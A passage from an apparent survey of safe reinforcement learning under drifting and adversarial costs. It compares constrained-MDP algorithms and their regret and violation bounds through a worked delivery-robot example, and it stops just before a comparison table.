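The following calculation is an illustration. Suppose the robot drives slowly every day, and the mean cost of doing so can drift by at most v per day. The robot estimates today's cost by averaging the last W days. By Hoeffding's inequality, chance accounts for an error of at most 1.36/√W with 95% confidence. The samples are about W/2 days old on average, so drift adds an error of at most about vW/2. The total is

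error ≤ 1.36/√W + vW/2.

This is smallest when W = (1.36/v)^(2/3). For v = 0.001, the best window is about 123 days. Chance then contributes 0.12 and drift 0.06, so the error is about 0.18. Slow driving has a cost of 0.05 and an input margin of 0.10, which is smaller than the error, so the robot can't use these measurements to show that it is still safe. The operator's original test covers 100 days at this rate of drift, and the robot's own data cannot extend that period.

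A different confidence bound could use the fact that bumps are rare. With five bumps in 100 days, the exact 95% upper limit on the average chance of a bump is about 0.10. Adding 0.05 for drift brings this to the threshold of 0.15, leaving no margin for trying anything else.

With the best window, the error is about 1.84 × v^(1/3), so halving the error requires drift to be eight times slower. For an error of 0.10, the drift must be at most 0.00016 a day, and at that rate the robot needs a window of about 415 days.

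This calculation assumes that the operator knows v. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) uses the same split into statistical error and drift error, but its algorithm chooses the window from the data. The algorithm's error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) starts with a window of one sample and enlarges it as long as a test on the data permits. These methods produce good estimates but are less useful for certifying safety. The remaining error still depends on the unknown drift, so the learner can't calculate how much to add to its estimate to be safe.

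The cube root reappears in the bounds for whole learning algorithms. A drift of v per episode uses up a budget of B = vT over the run. If each episode loses an amount proportional to v^(1/3), the total loss is proportional to

T × (B/T)^(1/3) = B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

This bound is sublinear in T if B stays fixed. If the drift continues at the same rate, B grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. The average loss per episode then never shrinks to zero.

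### Restarting a Lagrangian learner

Ding and Lavaei's algorithm, PROPD-PPO, is a Lagrangian method with two restart schedules. Its updates work as follows:

- The policy shifts probability towards actions with a high estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. At regular intervals, the learner resets the policy to choose all actions with equal probability.
- The learner estimates rewards, costs and transitions only from episodes since its last data restart. For problems with a finite table of states, the interval between these restarts is proportional to (T/B)^(2/3), which is the same power law as in the window calculation.
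- The learner updates the multiplier λ in the usual way but never resets it.

The reset keeps the learner exploring, but it also makes the learner periodically run a policy that nobody has checked. A robot that parks, drives slowly or drives fast with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.10 if fast driving has a cost of 0.25. If the cost of fast driving is 0.45, the expected cost is 0.167, so each reset breaks the limit.

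Ding and Lavaei prove bounds under either of two assumptions about the constraints. One is that the agent knows how much the costs and transitions will change between data restarts. The agent subtracts an allowance for this change from its cost estimates so that they stay optimistic. Some policy must meet the limit in every episode, but it needs no margin. Without a margin, λ has no natural upper limit, so the update includes a term that pulls it towards zero. Ding and Lavaei suggest this version for energy systems and supply chains, where demand forecasts are often available. It also suits problems where only the rewards change, such as chasing a moving target through a fixed maze.

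The other assumption is that some policy's cost is below the threshold by at least a known margin in every episode. This is Slater's condition with a known lower bound on ρ. The learner can then cap λ at 2H/ρ, which is 13.3 for the robot, and does not need a forecast of local change.

Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, the bounds for finite tables are:

| Assumption | Dynamic regret | Net violation |
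|---|---|---|
| Known local change, balanced setting | T^(3/4) (B + B*)^(1/3) | T^(3/4) (B + B*)^(1/3) |
| Known local change, setting that favours reward | T^(2/3) (B + B*)^(1/3) | T^(5/6) (B + B*)^(1/3) |
| Known margin ρ | T^(2/3) (B + B*)^(1/3) / ρ | T^(2/3) (B + B*)^(1/3) / ρ |

Suppose the cost of driving fast jumps from 0.25 to 0.45 halfway through a run of 10,000 days, so B is 0.20. The best policy moves a quarter of its probability from fast to slow, so B* is 0.5. With ρ = 0.15, the bound in the last row is a violation of about 2,700. A robot that drove fast every day would accumulate only 2,000, so at this length the bound doesn't rule out even the least safe policy. For a run of a million days, the bound is about 59,000, compared with 200,000 for driving fast every day.

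These bounds apply to net violation, which Ding and Lavaei justify partly by their applications. An energy supplier that falls short one week and has a surplus the next may balance its accounts over the year. They also argue that when costs are unknown and changing, the agent may be unable to satisfy the constraint in every episode. They describe the difficulty fairly, but net violation is still not a suitable measure for a robot among pedestrians. The user must also give the algorithm upper limits on B and B* before it starts.

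### Zero net violation, with or without a known budget

Triple-Q, which exceeded its obstacle limit in a slowly changing grid world, updates its multiplier λ only once per block of episodes. Wei and colleagues' version also restarts learning after each block, discarding its visit counts and value estimates but keeping λ. It raises its estimates of reward and safety to allow for change within a block, and it tightens the constraint by a margin ε, which shrinks as T^(−1/5) for longer runs.

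The algorithm is model-free, meaning it learns the value of each action directly without estimating transition probabilities. This saves a lot of memory, because a full transition table needs an entry for every possible next state.

Its dynamic regret is of order B^(1/3) T^(4/5), and its expected net violation over the whole run is zero. As in OptPess-PrimalDual, the tightened limit makes up for the estimation errors if the run is long enough.

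The guarantee applies only to very long runs, because the proof requires the margin ε to be at most half the Slater margin. Even for the three-action robot with ρ = 0.15 and B = 1, the run would have to last more than 10²⁷ days. Wei and colleagues report that their algorithm satisfied the constraint in the same grid world where Triple-Q failed, so the practical design seems to work much sooner, although the environment in that simulation changed only gradually.

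The theorem for finite tables also excludes most sudden changes. It assumes that the number of blocks times the largest change in any block is at most the budget B, so the change must be spread fairly evenly over the run. With many blocks, a single jump of size B breaks this assumption, even though the total change is within the budget.

The length of the blocks depends on B, which an operator will rarely know. Wei and colleagues therefore add a second level of restarts. They divide the run into epochs of T^(5/9) episodes and list possible values of B. At the start of each epoch, a bandit algorithm picks one of these values and starts a new copy of the learner that uses it, with λ reset to zero. At the end of the epoch, it scores the choice and becomes more likely to pick values that have scored well.

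Wei and colleagues' score counts an epoch's reward only if the epoch met the constraint, and always adds a small credit for measured safety. A score based only on reward would make the bandit algorithm favour budgets that led the learner to break the limit, and a score of zero for every violating epoch would treat a small violation like a large one. Because the score covers a whole epoch, the learner finds out that a guess was bad by running it for that long, possibly with unsafe policies.

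This version again has zero expected net violation for very long runs, but its regret grows as T^(8/9). Halving the average regret per episode takes 512 times as many episodes, compared with 32 times when the budget is known and four times for a √T bound. The list of possible budgets also depends on the Slater margin, so the operator still needs to know something about how safe the safest policy is.

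Wei and colleagues also give an algorithm for large problems whose rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. It doesn't need a limit on local change. Its regret and net violation are of order B^(1/4) T^(3/4), and tightening the constraint can again reduce the net violation to zero in long runs.

### Distance from a fixed reference

Bounds on positive violation require a different measure of change. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, compare every episode with one fixed reference instead of with the previous episode. For a single cost, their corruption is

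C = the smallest possible value of Σₜ ‖cₜ − c‖₁ over all fixed cost tables c,

where ‖cₜ − c‖₁ adds up the differences over all states and actions. They define a similar quantity for rewards and use the larger of the two. The transition probabilities are unknown but must stay fixed.

Corruption and variation budgets can rank the same changes in opposite orders. The table compares two ways in which the cost of fast driving could change over 10,000 days:

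| Change | B | B* | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting jump from 0.25 to 0.45 halfway through | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 separate single days at 0.45, otherwise 0.25 | 40 | 100 | 20 |

A lasting jump uses little of the variation budget, but it puts half of all days far from any fixed reference. Brief disturbances, such as street markets, use more of the budget but leave most days close to the reference. Measuring corruption therefore suits an environment that keeps returning to normal, while a variation budget suits one that settles into new conditions.

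NS-SOPS, the simpler of the two algorithms in the 2024 paper, needs to know C. After N observations of an action, its error margin is

√(Z/N) + C/N + C/T,

where Z is a logarithmic factor. The first term covers chance. The second covers the possibility that all the corruption fell on the N episodes in which the learner took this action. The last covers the difference between the reference and the average over the whole run. The learner subtracts the margin from each cost estimate, adds it to each reward estimate and solves a linear program for the best policy.

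With high probability, both regret and positive violation are of order √T + C. That sum is 120 for the street markets and 1,100 for the lasting jump, again leaving out constants and the size of the problem.

Because the cost estimates are optimistic, a larger assumed C makes the learner more permissive. Overestimating C worsens the bound on violation. Underestimating it leaves that bound unchanged, but the learner may rule out the best policy and lose reward.

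If C is unknown, the Lag-FTRL algorithm runs copies of NS-SOPS, each with a different guess for C (2, 4, 8 and so on). For 10,000 episodes, it runs 14 copies. A master algorithm picks one copy for each episode and shifts its choices towards copies with high reward and low violation. The order of the bounds stays the same, but setting the master's penalty for positive violation requires a lower bound on ρ.

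These rates look much better than those of Ding and Lavaei or Wei and colleagues, but the benchmarks differ. Stradi and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraint on average over the run. The other two papers use a dynamic benchmark, which can change between episodes but must satisfy the constraint in each one. Suppose fast driving has a cost of 0 on quiet days and 0.30 on busy days, and the robot's only alternative is to park. If half the days are busy, driving fast every day meets the limit of 0.15 on average and earns 0.90 a day. The dynamic benchmark can drive fast with probability only one half on each busy day, so it earns 0.675 a day on average. In other problems the dynamic benchmark is harder to match because it can adapt to each episode, so neither kind of regret bound implies the other.

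A weakness of the 2024 method is that its C includes changes in reward, so rewards that vary freely can make the bound on violation useless even when costs are fixed. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness for bandits, where each episode is a single decision. Its C counts only changes in the constraints, and the learner doesn't need its value as an input. If the learner observes the cost of every action after each episode, regret and positive violation are both of order √T + C.

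For a learner that sees only the costs of the actions it takes, as a robot does, the 2026 paper proposes an algorithm called ExpOpt-ConOMD. It first tries every action √T times, then chooses among policies that look safe under optimistic cost estimates. Positive violation is still of order √T + C, but regret rises to order √T + C√T. The initial trials are necessary for the proof because the effect of corruption on an estimate shrinks only as the learner repeats the action. If rewards keep changing, the learner may otherwise have little reason to repeat the actions that the best policy uses.

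In a 10,000-day run, the robot would begin with 100 days each of parking, slow driving and fast driving. The fast days alone add 10 to its positive violation. With its constants included, the bound is above 20,000 for this run even if the costs never change, so it rules out no possible outcome. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret is unavoidable when the learner sees only its own costs.

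The algorithms compare as follows, with constants, logarithms, problem size and the factors for B and B* left out:

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | Can transitions change? | Must be known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROPD-PPO, local change known | T^(3/4), dynamic | T^(3/4), net | Yes | B, B* and the change between restarts |
| PROPD-PPO, margin known | T^(2/3)/ρ, dynamic | T^(2/3)/ρ, net | Yes | B, B* and a lower bound on ρ |
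| Triple-Q with restarts | T^(4/5), dynamic | 0 in very long runs, net | Yes | B and the largest change per block |
| Triple-Q with double restarts | T^(8/9), dynamic | 0 in very long runs, net | Yes | The Slater margin |
| NS-SOPS | √T + C, static | √T + C, positive | No | C |
| Lag-FTRL | √T + C, static | √T + C, positive | No | A lower bound on ρ |
| ExpOpt-ConOMD | √T + C√T, static | √T + C, positive | Bandits only | That some action is always strictly safe |

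### Safety at every step under drift

None of these algorithms keeps every episode safe. The closest result comes from Li and colleagues, who tested TVSafeOpt, the version of SafeOpt with a shrinking safe set, on gas compressors. Their result is for a simpler problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks a setting from a finite list and has no states to move between.

TVSafeOpt needs a safe seed and a known limit L(t) on how much any safety value can change in one time step. At each step, it widens its previous confidence intervals by L(t) and then narrows them again where new measurements allow. A setting x′ stays in or joins the safe set only if some setting x in the previous set satisfies

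l(x) − Lₓ × distance(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0,

The first two terms come from SafeMDP's expansion rule, where Lₓ is the smoothness limit. The last term is a margin for change that may happen before the next step.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set then satisfies every constraint for the whole run, even as the constraints change. The proof also requires the safety functions to be smooth in time and across settings, with a known bound on their irregularity. The reward is also guaranteed to be near-optimal, but only if the problem stops changing for long enough.

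A CMDP learner with a known baseline could in principle do something similar by adding the largest possible drift to its pessimistic cost estimates every day. But new measurements would have to reduce the estimates at least as fast as the drift allowance raised them. In the window calculation, this happens only if the cost of slow driving drifts by less than about 0.00016 a day and the robot drives slowly every day. If the transitions also changed, the learner would need a further allowance, because transitions affect how often the robot reaches each state.

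TVSafeOpt has the same difficulty when change is fast or measurements are noisy. Its safe set can become empty, either because no setting is safe any more or because the algorithm can no longer certify one, and the algorithm then terminates. A parked robot may be able to wait for new instructions, but a compressor station still has to run at some setting, and the guarantee doesn't cover the setting the operator chooses next.

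## Guarantees when costs can change arbitrarily

A variation budget is of little use to an operator who must allow for any change. Researchers model this case with an adversary, an imagined opponent who picks the rewards or costs of each episode and may react to what the learner has done. A guarantee that holds against an adversary holds for every pattern of change, so it is useful even on streets, where no such opponent exists. An adversary who controls only the rewards does little damage, but one who controls the costs can force any learner to give up either safety or a fixed share of the reward.

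### Arbitrary rewards with fixed costs

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, and Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, showed that a learner without a cost limit can do almost as well as the best single policy chosen with hindsight, even when rewards change arbitrarily. The benchmark has to be a single policy because no learner could match a benchmark that switches policies to suit every change in the rewards.

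A cost limit adds little difficulty if the cost distributions and transitions are fixed, because the set of safe policies stays the same throughout the run. For example, given a safe baseline, MA-OPS keeps every episode safe and has regret of order √T.

### Why arbitrary costs are different

If the adversary also controls the costs, the set of safe policies changes over time. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no algorithm can then guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear constraint violation. They measured regret against the best fixed policy that satisfies the cost limit on average over the run.

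A longer version of the earlier example with quiet and busy days shows why. The robot either parks or drives fast, which earns 0.90 a day and has a cost of 0 on quiet days and 0.30 on busy ones. It chooses each morning before it knows how busy the day will be. The run lasts 10,000 days, and the first 5,000 are all busy. The adversary then picks one of two futures:

- In the quiet future, every remaining day is quiet. Half of all days are busy, so driving fast every day costs exactly 0.15 on average. The best fixed policy earns 9,000.
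- In the mixed future, each remaining day is quiet or busy with equal probability. About 7,500 days are busy in total, so the best fixed policy drives fast on two thirds of days and earns 6,000.

The table assumes that the robot recognises the future as soon as it begins and keeps its net violation at or below zero:

| First 5,000 days | Regret in the quiet future | Regret in the mixed future |
|---|---|---|
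| Fast every day | 0 | 1,500 |
| Fast on five days in six | 750 | 750 |
| Fast every second day | 2,250 | −750 |

A robot that drives fast from the start builds up a net violation of 750 by the halfway point. In the quiet future this cancels out, but in the mixed future the robot has to park for the remaining 5,000 days to make up for it. A cautious robot has no violation to make up for, but in the quiet future it has already missed thousands of days of higher reward.

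Allowing some violation doesn't help much. Let n be half the run, f the number of fast days in the first half, and V the net violation at the end. Regret in the quiet future is at least 0.9(n − f). In the mixed future, the robot can drive fast on at most 2n − f + V/0.15 days in total, so its regret is at least 0.9f − 0.6n − 6V. These two bounds add up to 0.3n − 6V. In one of the futures, regret is therefore at least

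0.15n − 3V = 0.075T − 3V.

If V grows more slowly than T, regret must grow in proportion to T. The same is true if positive violation grows more slowly than T, because positive violation is never smaller than net violation.

In this example, the robot has a perfect baseline because it knows that parking has zero cost every day. This safe starting policy lets the robot avoid violations, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will also earn the benchmark's reward.

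In a game described by Mannor and colleagues, an adversary reacts to the learner by choosing whether each day is busy or quiet. A bold action always earns 1, and its cost is 1 above the limit on busy days and 1 below it on quiet days. A cautious action always has a cost 1 below the limit, but it earns nothing on quiet days and loses 1 on busy ones. The adversary keeps the days busy until the learner's share of bold actions falls to three quarters or less. This must happen eventually if the learner is to meet the limit, because on busy days the limit allows a share of only one half. The adversary then adds as many quiet days as there have been busy ones and starts again. At the end of each cycle, half of all days have been busy, so always choosing the bold action would have satisfied the limit and earned 1 a day. The learner has chosen it on at most seven eighths of days and earned at most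 7/8 a day, and this gap persists however long the game lasts.

They also show what reward a learner can attain. In the robot example, the best fixed policy earns 0.90 a day if q is at most one half, and 0.45/q otherwise, where q is the share of busy days. The learner can attain the convex hull of this curve, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above it, here the straight line 0.90 − 0.45q. With half the days busy, the robot can guarantee 0.675 a day but not 0.90. For a single cost limit, no strategy can guarantee more than the hull.

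This also explains why arbitrary rewards are harmless when costs are fixed. Each policy's reward is then a straight line in q, and the set of safe policies does not depend on q. The best safe reward is therefore the maximum of a fixed set of straight lines, which is convex, so the learner loses nothing by achieving only the hull.

The strategy that attains the hull relies on calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of being busy turn out to be busy. Each morning, the learner picks the best policy for the forecast. The learner's average cost then meets the limit in the long run, but its cost on individual days can exceed the limit.

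### Settling for a fraction of the reward

Most later work keeps violation sublinear and accepts only a fraction of the best reward. The fraction comes from a simple mixture. Suppose some policy stays below the limit by at least ρ in every episode, whatever the adversary does. This is a stronger condition than having a margin on average. Run that policy with probability H/(H + ρ) and any other policy with probability ρ/(H + ρ). The other policy can exceed the limit by at most H, so the expected excess is at most

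H × ρ/(H + ρ) − ρ × H/(H + ρ) = 0.

The mixture is therefore safe in every episode. Because rewards are never negative, the mixture earns at least ρ/(H + ρ) of the other policy's reward, which is one tenth when ρ = 1 and H = 9.

For the robot, ρ is 0.15 and a day's cost can exceed the limit by at most 0.85, so the other policy's share can be 0.15/(0.85 + 0.15), or 15%. An operator who knows that parking always has zero cost can use this mixture from the first day. Each morning the robot runs its most promising policy with probability 0.15 and otherwise parks. This is the S-OPS mixing rule with the pessimistic cost estimate held at its maximum. It satisfies the hard constraint against any adversary, but the probability stays at 0.15 however much data the robot collects.

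Algorithms that don't know the safe policy can get a similar fraction by competing with such mixtures, but they may violate the constraint while they learn. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* that the fraction for bandits, ρ/(1 + ρ), matches a known lower bound. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a larger fraction for bandits in general.

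### The best of both worlds

An operator rarely knows in advance whether costs will follow a fixed distribution or change arbitrarily. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has guarantees for both cases without being told which one applies. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the first such algorithm for CMDPs, PDGD-OPS.

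PDGD-OPS is a Lagrangian method in which one online learner updates the policy and another updates the multiplier λ. If the costs have fixed distributions, regret and net violation are both of order √T, even when rewards are arbitrary. If the costs are arbitrary, net violation is still of order √T, but the learner is guaranteed only a fraction ρ/(H + ρ) of the benchmark's reward, minus a term of order √T. With ρ = 1 and H = 9, it may lose nine tenths of the benchmark's reward.

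The algorithm doesn't need to know ρ. Each of its two learners keeps its regret low over every block of consecutive episodes, not just over the whole run. Good results early therefore can't offset a long bad stretch later, which keeps λ from growing indefinitely. With m cost limits, λ provably stays below 20mH²/ρ², which is 1,620 for ρ = 1, H = 9 and a single limit.

The guarantee for arbitrary costs also requires at least 1,620⁴, or about 7 trillion, episodes. PDGD-OPS caps λ at T^(1/4), where T is the number of episodes, and the proof requires this cap to be at least 1,620. At one episode per second, such a run would take about 220,000 years. In shorter runs, this guarantee does not apply, but the algorithm still has bounds of order T^(3/4) if the cost distributions are fixed.

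PDGD-OPS also needs the reward and cost of every action in every state after each episode. Even if a robot stayed parked, the algorithm would need to be told whether driving fast would have hit someone. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Its algorithm, PDB-PS, uses only the rewards and costs of the actions it takes, and updates the policy state by state instead of solving an optimisation problem over all states at once. It secures the same fraction, up to a constant, but the required run length in the example rises to about 7 quadrillion episodes.

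They also prove a guarantee against a less demanding benchmark, the best fixed policy that satisfies the limit in every episode. Regret and net violation can then both be of order √T, even if costs are arbitrary. The impossibility result doesn't apply because its benchmark offsets high costs in some episodes with low costs in others.

The lower benchmark can be worth more than a fraction of the higher one. In the robot's quiet future, the lower benchmark is the best policy that is safe every day, which drives fast with probability one half and earns 0.45 a day. The higher benchmark earns 0.90 a day, but the fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) is 0.13, which leaves about 0.12 a day.

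*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a compromise, the "K-benchmark", which has to meet the limit over every window of K rounds. With K = 1, it has to be safe in every round, and with K = T it only has to be safe on average over the whole run. Regret and violation can both be sublinear as long as K grows more slowly than T. A longer window helps when quiet and busy days alternate quickly. It makes no difference in the robot example unless the window is longer than 5,000 days, because the first 5,000 days are all busy.

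### A changing set of allowed policies

Bernasconi and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a set of policies that look safe on current evidence. The learner recalculates this set after each round and adjusts its policy within the set to raise reward. It estimates the set from an average of past costs that gives recent measurements more weight when costs change.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* extends this method to CMDPs with an algorithm called WC-OPS. After the N-th observation of an action, WC-OPS moves its cost estimate towards the new measurement by a fraction

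β = (1 + Γ)/N

of the difference. If Γ = 0, the result is the ordinary average. Γ becomes positive only when the total observed excess cost is higher than fixed distributions would plausibly produce. With N = 1,000 and Γ = 99, for example, β is 0.1 instead of 0.001, and ten new measurements make up about 65% of the estimate.

WC-OPS improves on the Lagrangian algorithms. With fixed cost distributions, both regret and positive violation are of order √T, even if no policy is strictly below the limit. With arbitrary costs, net violation is of order √T whatever the value of ρ, but there is still no bound on positive violation. The learner gives more weight to recent costs only after it has accumulated too much excess, so it reacts to violations instead of preventing them.

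The guaranteed reward is a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward any policy could earn without a cost limit, where ρ is the safe policy's smallest margin at any single step, across all episodes and all states it visits. If the safe policy has a total margin of 1 spread evenly over nine steps, ρ is 1/9 and the fraction is one tenth. If it has no margin at even one step, the fraction can fall to zero, but the bound on violation still holds.

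The trigger for Γ is too high to be reached in short runs. For the three-action robot over 10,000 days, with δ = 0.01, it reaches about 25,600 by the last day, while the total excess cannot be more than 8,500 even if the robot hits something every day. Γ therefore stays at zero, and WC-OPS uses the same slow-moving average that kept the robot unsafe for centuries after a jump in costs. The bound on violation only becomes informative after about a million days, though PDGD-OPS would need more than 600 billion days for the same robot.

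In the main experiments, WC-OPS had about the same regret as the linear-programming algorithm of Efroni and colleagues but clearly less constraint violation. These experiments used fixed reward and cost distributions, so they don't test how the algorithm reacts to an adversary.

### Costs that are only slightly adversarial

Best-of-both-worlds algorithms guarantee only a fraction of the reward when costs can change arbitrarily, and a few unusual days can be enough to put a problem in this category. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, by Stradi and colleagues, gives bounds for bandits that worsen gradually as the corruption C, or departure from the fixed case, grows. The learner still competes with the full reward of the best fixed mixture of actions that is safe on average.

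Their algorithm for learners that see every action's cost, ConOMD-FS, ignores C when deciding which policies look safe. It may therefore exclude the best mixture at first. But a blend of that mixture with the safest policy always remains allowed if the best mixture's share is

ρ / (ρ + 2C/t),

where t is the number of rounds so far. This share rises towards 1 as data accumulate. For the robot with ρ = 0.15, and the two values of C calculated earlier for street markets and for a lasting jump in costs, it is:

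| Days so far | C = 20 (street markets) | C = 1,000 (lasting jump) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

To follow this rising benchmark, the learner always gives every action at least a small probability, so that it can quickly return to one it had almost stopped using. The proof divides the run into phases that double in length and compares the learner with a single blend in each phase. The total lost reward is at most 2C/ρ times the number of phases, plus the usual √T term.

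These bounds are consistent with the impossibility result. In the robot's quiet future, the cost is 0.30 on half the days and 0 on the other half, so C is 0.15T and the regret bound grows in proportion to T. With the street markets, the bound on positive violation over 10,000 days is about 6,400 for δ = 0.01, which is too close to the largest possible total of 8,500 to reassure an operator.

The guarantees for arbitrary costs compare as follows, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem:

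| Algorithm | Reward guarantee | Violation, arbitrary costs | Violation, fixed costs | Costs the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDGD-OPS | ρ/(H + ρ) of the best policy that is safe on average | √T, net | √T, net | All |
| PDB-PS | The same fraction, or all of the best policy that is safe in every episode | √T, net | √T, net | Its own |
| WC-OPS | ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best policy without a limit | √T, net | √T, positive | Its own |
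| ConOMD-FS (bandits) | All of the best mixture that is safe on average, less √T + C | √T + C, positive | √T, positive | All |

### Arbitrary transitions

The three CMDP algorithms in this table assume that the unknown transition probabilities never change (bandits have no transitions). If an adversary could also change the transitions, even finding a safe policy could take exponentially long.

For example, suppose the robot makes 20 left-or-right decisions a day. Its cost is 0 if it follows one particular sequence, which is the same every day, and 1 otherwise. After each of the first 19 decisions, it sees sign A or sign B, one of which means it is still on the right route. If the meaning of the signs never changes, the robot can map all 78 possible transitions in at most 78 days and work out the safe sequence.

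Now the adversary randomly swaps the meaning of each sign every morning. The signs look random to the robot, so it learns only at the end of the day whether the whole sequence was right. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences. On average, the robot tries about 524,000 wrong ones before finding the safe one, which takes over 1,400 years, and it breaks the limit every day until then. The safe policy has zero cost every day, and only the transitions change. If an operator gave the robot that sequence as a baseline, it would not need to search.

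Even-Dar and colleagues gave efficient algorithms for arbitrary rewards with fixed dynamics, but showed that the problem becomes computationally hard when the dynamics change over time.

The fixed mixture with a known baseline still satisfies the constraint when transitions change arbitrarily, because its safety depends only on the baseline's margin and the highest possible cost. But the operator must know that the baseline keeps its margin under every change the adversary could make.

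## Detecting and forecasting change in practice

Protecting against every possible change restricts how often a learner can try new policies. A delivery robot that must stay within its limit whatever happens on the streets can run an untested policy on only 15% of days. But many real changes follow a pattern, such as crowds that grow over the summer or pavements that get wet and dry again. A learner that recognises or predicts such changes could limit its caution to the days that need it. This works only if the learner detects a change before it causes harm and still has a safe option when a prediction is wrong.

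### Forecasting a policy's performance

Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, predict how well a policy will do from how well it would have done in past episodes. Their algorithm, SPIN, starts with a policy that the operator already trusts and replaces it only if a new one is likely to perform at least as well. According to the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper and the survey by Tomashevskiy, SPIN works as follows:

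- It estimates what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode. This takes importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the candidate would have chosen more often. If the robot drove fast with probability 0.5 one day and the candidate would have done so with probability 0.6, the reward from that fast day counts 1.2 times.
- It fits a straight line through these estimates and extends it to the coming episodes.
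- It creates many artificial versions of the data by randomly changing how far each estimate lies from the line, then fits a new line to each version. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is.
- It picks the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound and tests it on data set aside for this purpose. If the candidate fails, SPIN runs the trusted policy.

Suppose the estimates for a candidate policy have fallen steadily from 0.70 to 0.50 over 100 days, while the trusted policy earns 0.52. The candidate's average of 0.60 is higher, but a line fitted to the estimates predicts about 0.50 for the next day, so the robot avoids a bad switch and keeps the trusted policy.

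Sudden changes are harder to forecast. If the candidate earned 0.70 for 90 days and has earned 0.30 for the ten days since roadworks began, the line still predicts 0.55, so a robot that relied on the line alone would still prefer the candidate.

SPIN's guarantee assumes that performance changes smoothly. One NeurIPS reviewer found it unclear what this assumption means for the underlying rewards and transitions, and another questioned how many real problems satisfy it. In simulations of a recommender system and of diabetes treatment, SPIN outperformed methods that seek safe improvements but ignore change. The first reviewer also noted that the experiments don't show how much each part of the algorithm contributes.

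"Safe" here means no worse than the trusted policy, which can be very different from staying below a cost limit. If performance is the robot's reward, driving fast every day counts as a safe improvement on driving slowly, because it earns 0.90 instead of 0.20. The definition suits diabetes treatment better, because performance there can measure the patient's health. Even then, the trusted policy may become dangerous when conditions change, and a new policy only has to match it to count as safe.

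### Inferring hidden conditions

An agent can also look for the cause of a change. Many methods assume the environment has a hidden context, a few properties that the agent cannot observe directly, such as how slippery the pavement is. The agent infers this context from how the environment responds to its actions.

For example, suppose the pavement is wet on 20% of mornings. When the robot brakes, it skids with probability 0.1 on dry pavement and 0.6 on wet pavement. After one skid, the probability that the pavement is wet rises to 60%, and after two in a row, to 90%. The robot learns about the rain before anyone gets hurt if it skids on an empty stretch, but if it first brakes hard in front of a pedestrian, it may learn from a collision.

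Context-aware safe reinforcement learning (CASRL), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses this idea for planning. According to Tomashevskiy, a neural network infers the context from recent data, and a model uses that context to predict the next state. The agent plans several steps ahead and looks for actions that are unlikely to lead to an unsafe state. It gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and trains more often on the rare unsafe events in its data.

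CASRL also guards against a wrong guess about the context by checking the predicted states twice, once with a model that uses the inferred context and once with a model that ignores it. The second check can catch some errors, but the model without context can only reflect the conditions it was trained on. CASRL assumes that the context changes only at the start of an episode, which would not hold if rain began in the middle of a delivery.

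Safe meta-learning uses experience from earlier tasks to adapt faster to new ones. In Meta-SRL, which Khattar and colleagues introduced in 2024, an inner layer learns each task with a constrained policy method, and an outer layer compares tasks and adjusts the starting policy and learning rate for the next one. If the tasks are similar, the agent starts closer to a good policy and needs fewer episodes to reach it.

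The danger is a new task that resembles earlier ones but differs in how risky the actions are. Suppose the robot has worked in ten districts where the best policy was to choose slow or fast driving with equal probability. It would start in the eleventh with the same policy, which breaks the limit from the first day if fast driving is more dangerous there. Meta-SRL's guarantee bounds the expected violation across tasks, so unsafe episodes like this remain possible.

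Wen and colleagues address the period before the agent knows which task it faces. Their method, PEARL+, trains the initial policy to be safe across tasks before adapting it to the current one. Yuan and colleagues (2025) predict the next task. Their method, masked FTLPP, assumes that tasks follow one another with fixed probabilities, so the agent can learn which task tends to come next and choose policy settings in advance.

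Masked FTLPP relies on a separate component, an action mask, for safety. For each task, it takes a list of unsafe states and finds the other states from which the agent could enter them in one step. The mask then replaces any action that would lead into either group. A robot near an open stairwell would therefore also avoid the squares from which one wrong move could send it down the stairs. A wrong forecast of the next task reduces reward, but the mask still protects the robot as long as the list of unsafe states is correct.

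### What these methods must already know

Someone has to supply that list for every future task. Tomashevskiy considers this unrealistic, since an operator may know the hazards in the first few tasks but not in all later ones. When the robot moves to a new district, it can avoid an unfamiliar stairwell only if its map already marks the stairwell as unsafe.

Other methods for changing environments rely on similar knowledge. Carr and colleagues (2023) extended shields to agents that cannot observe their full state. Their shield uses past actions and observations to track every state the agent could be in, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. But the designers have to specify in advance which states to reach and which to avoid.

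The assumptions and guarantees in the survey compare as follows for five of its eleven methods:

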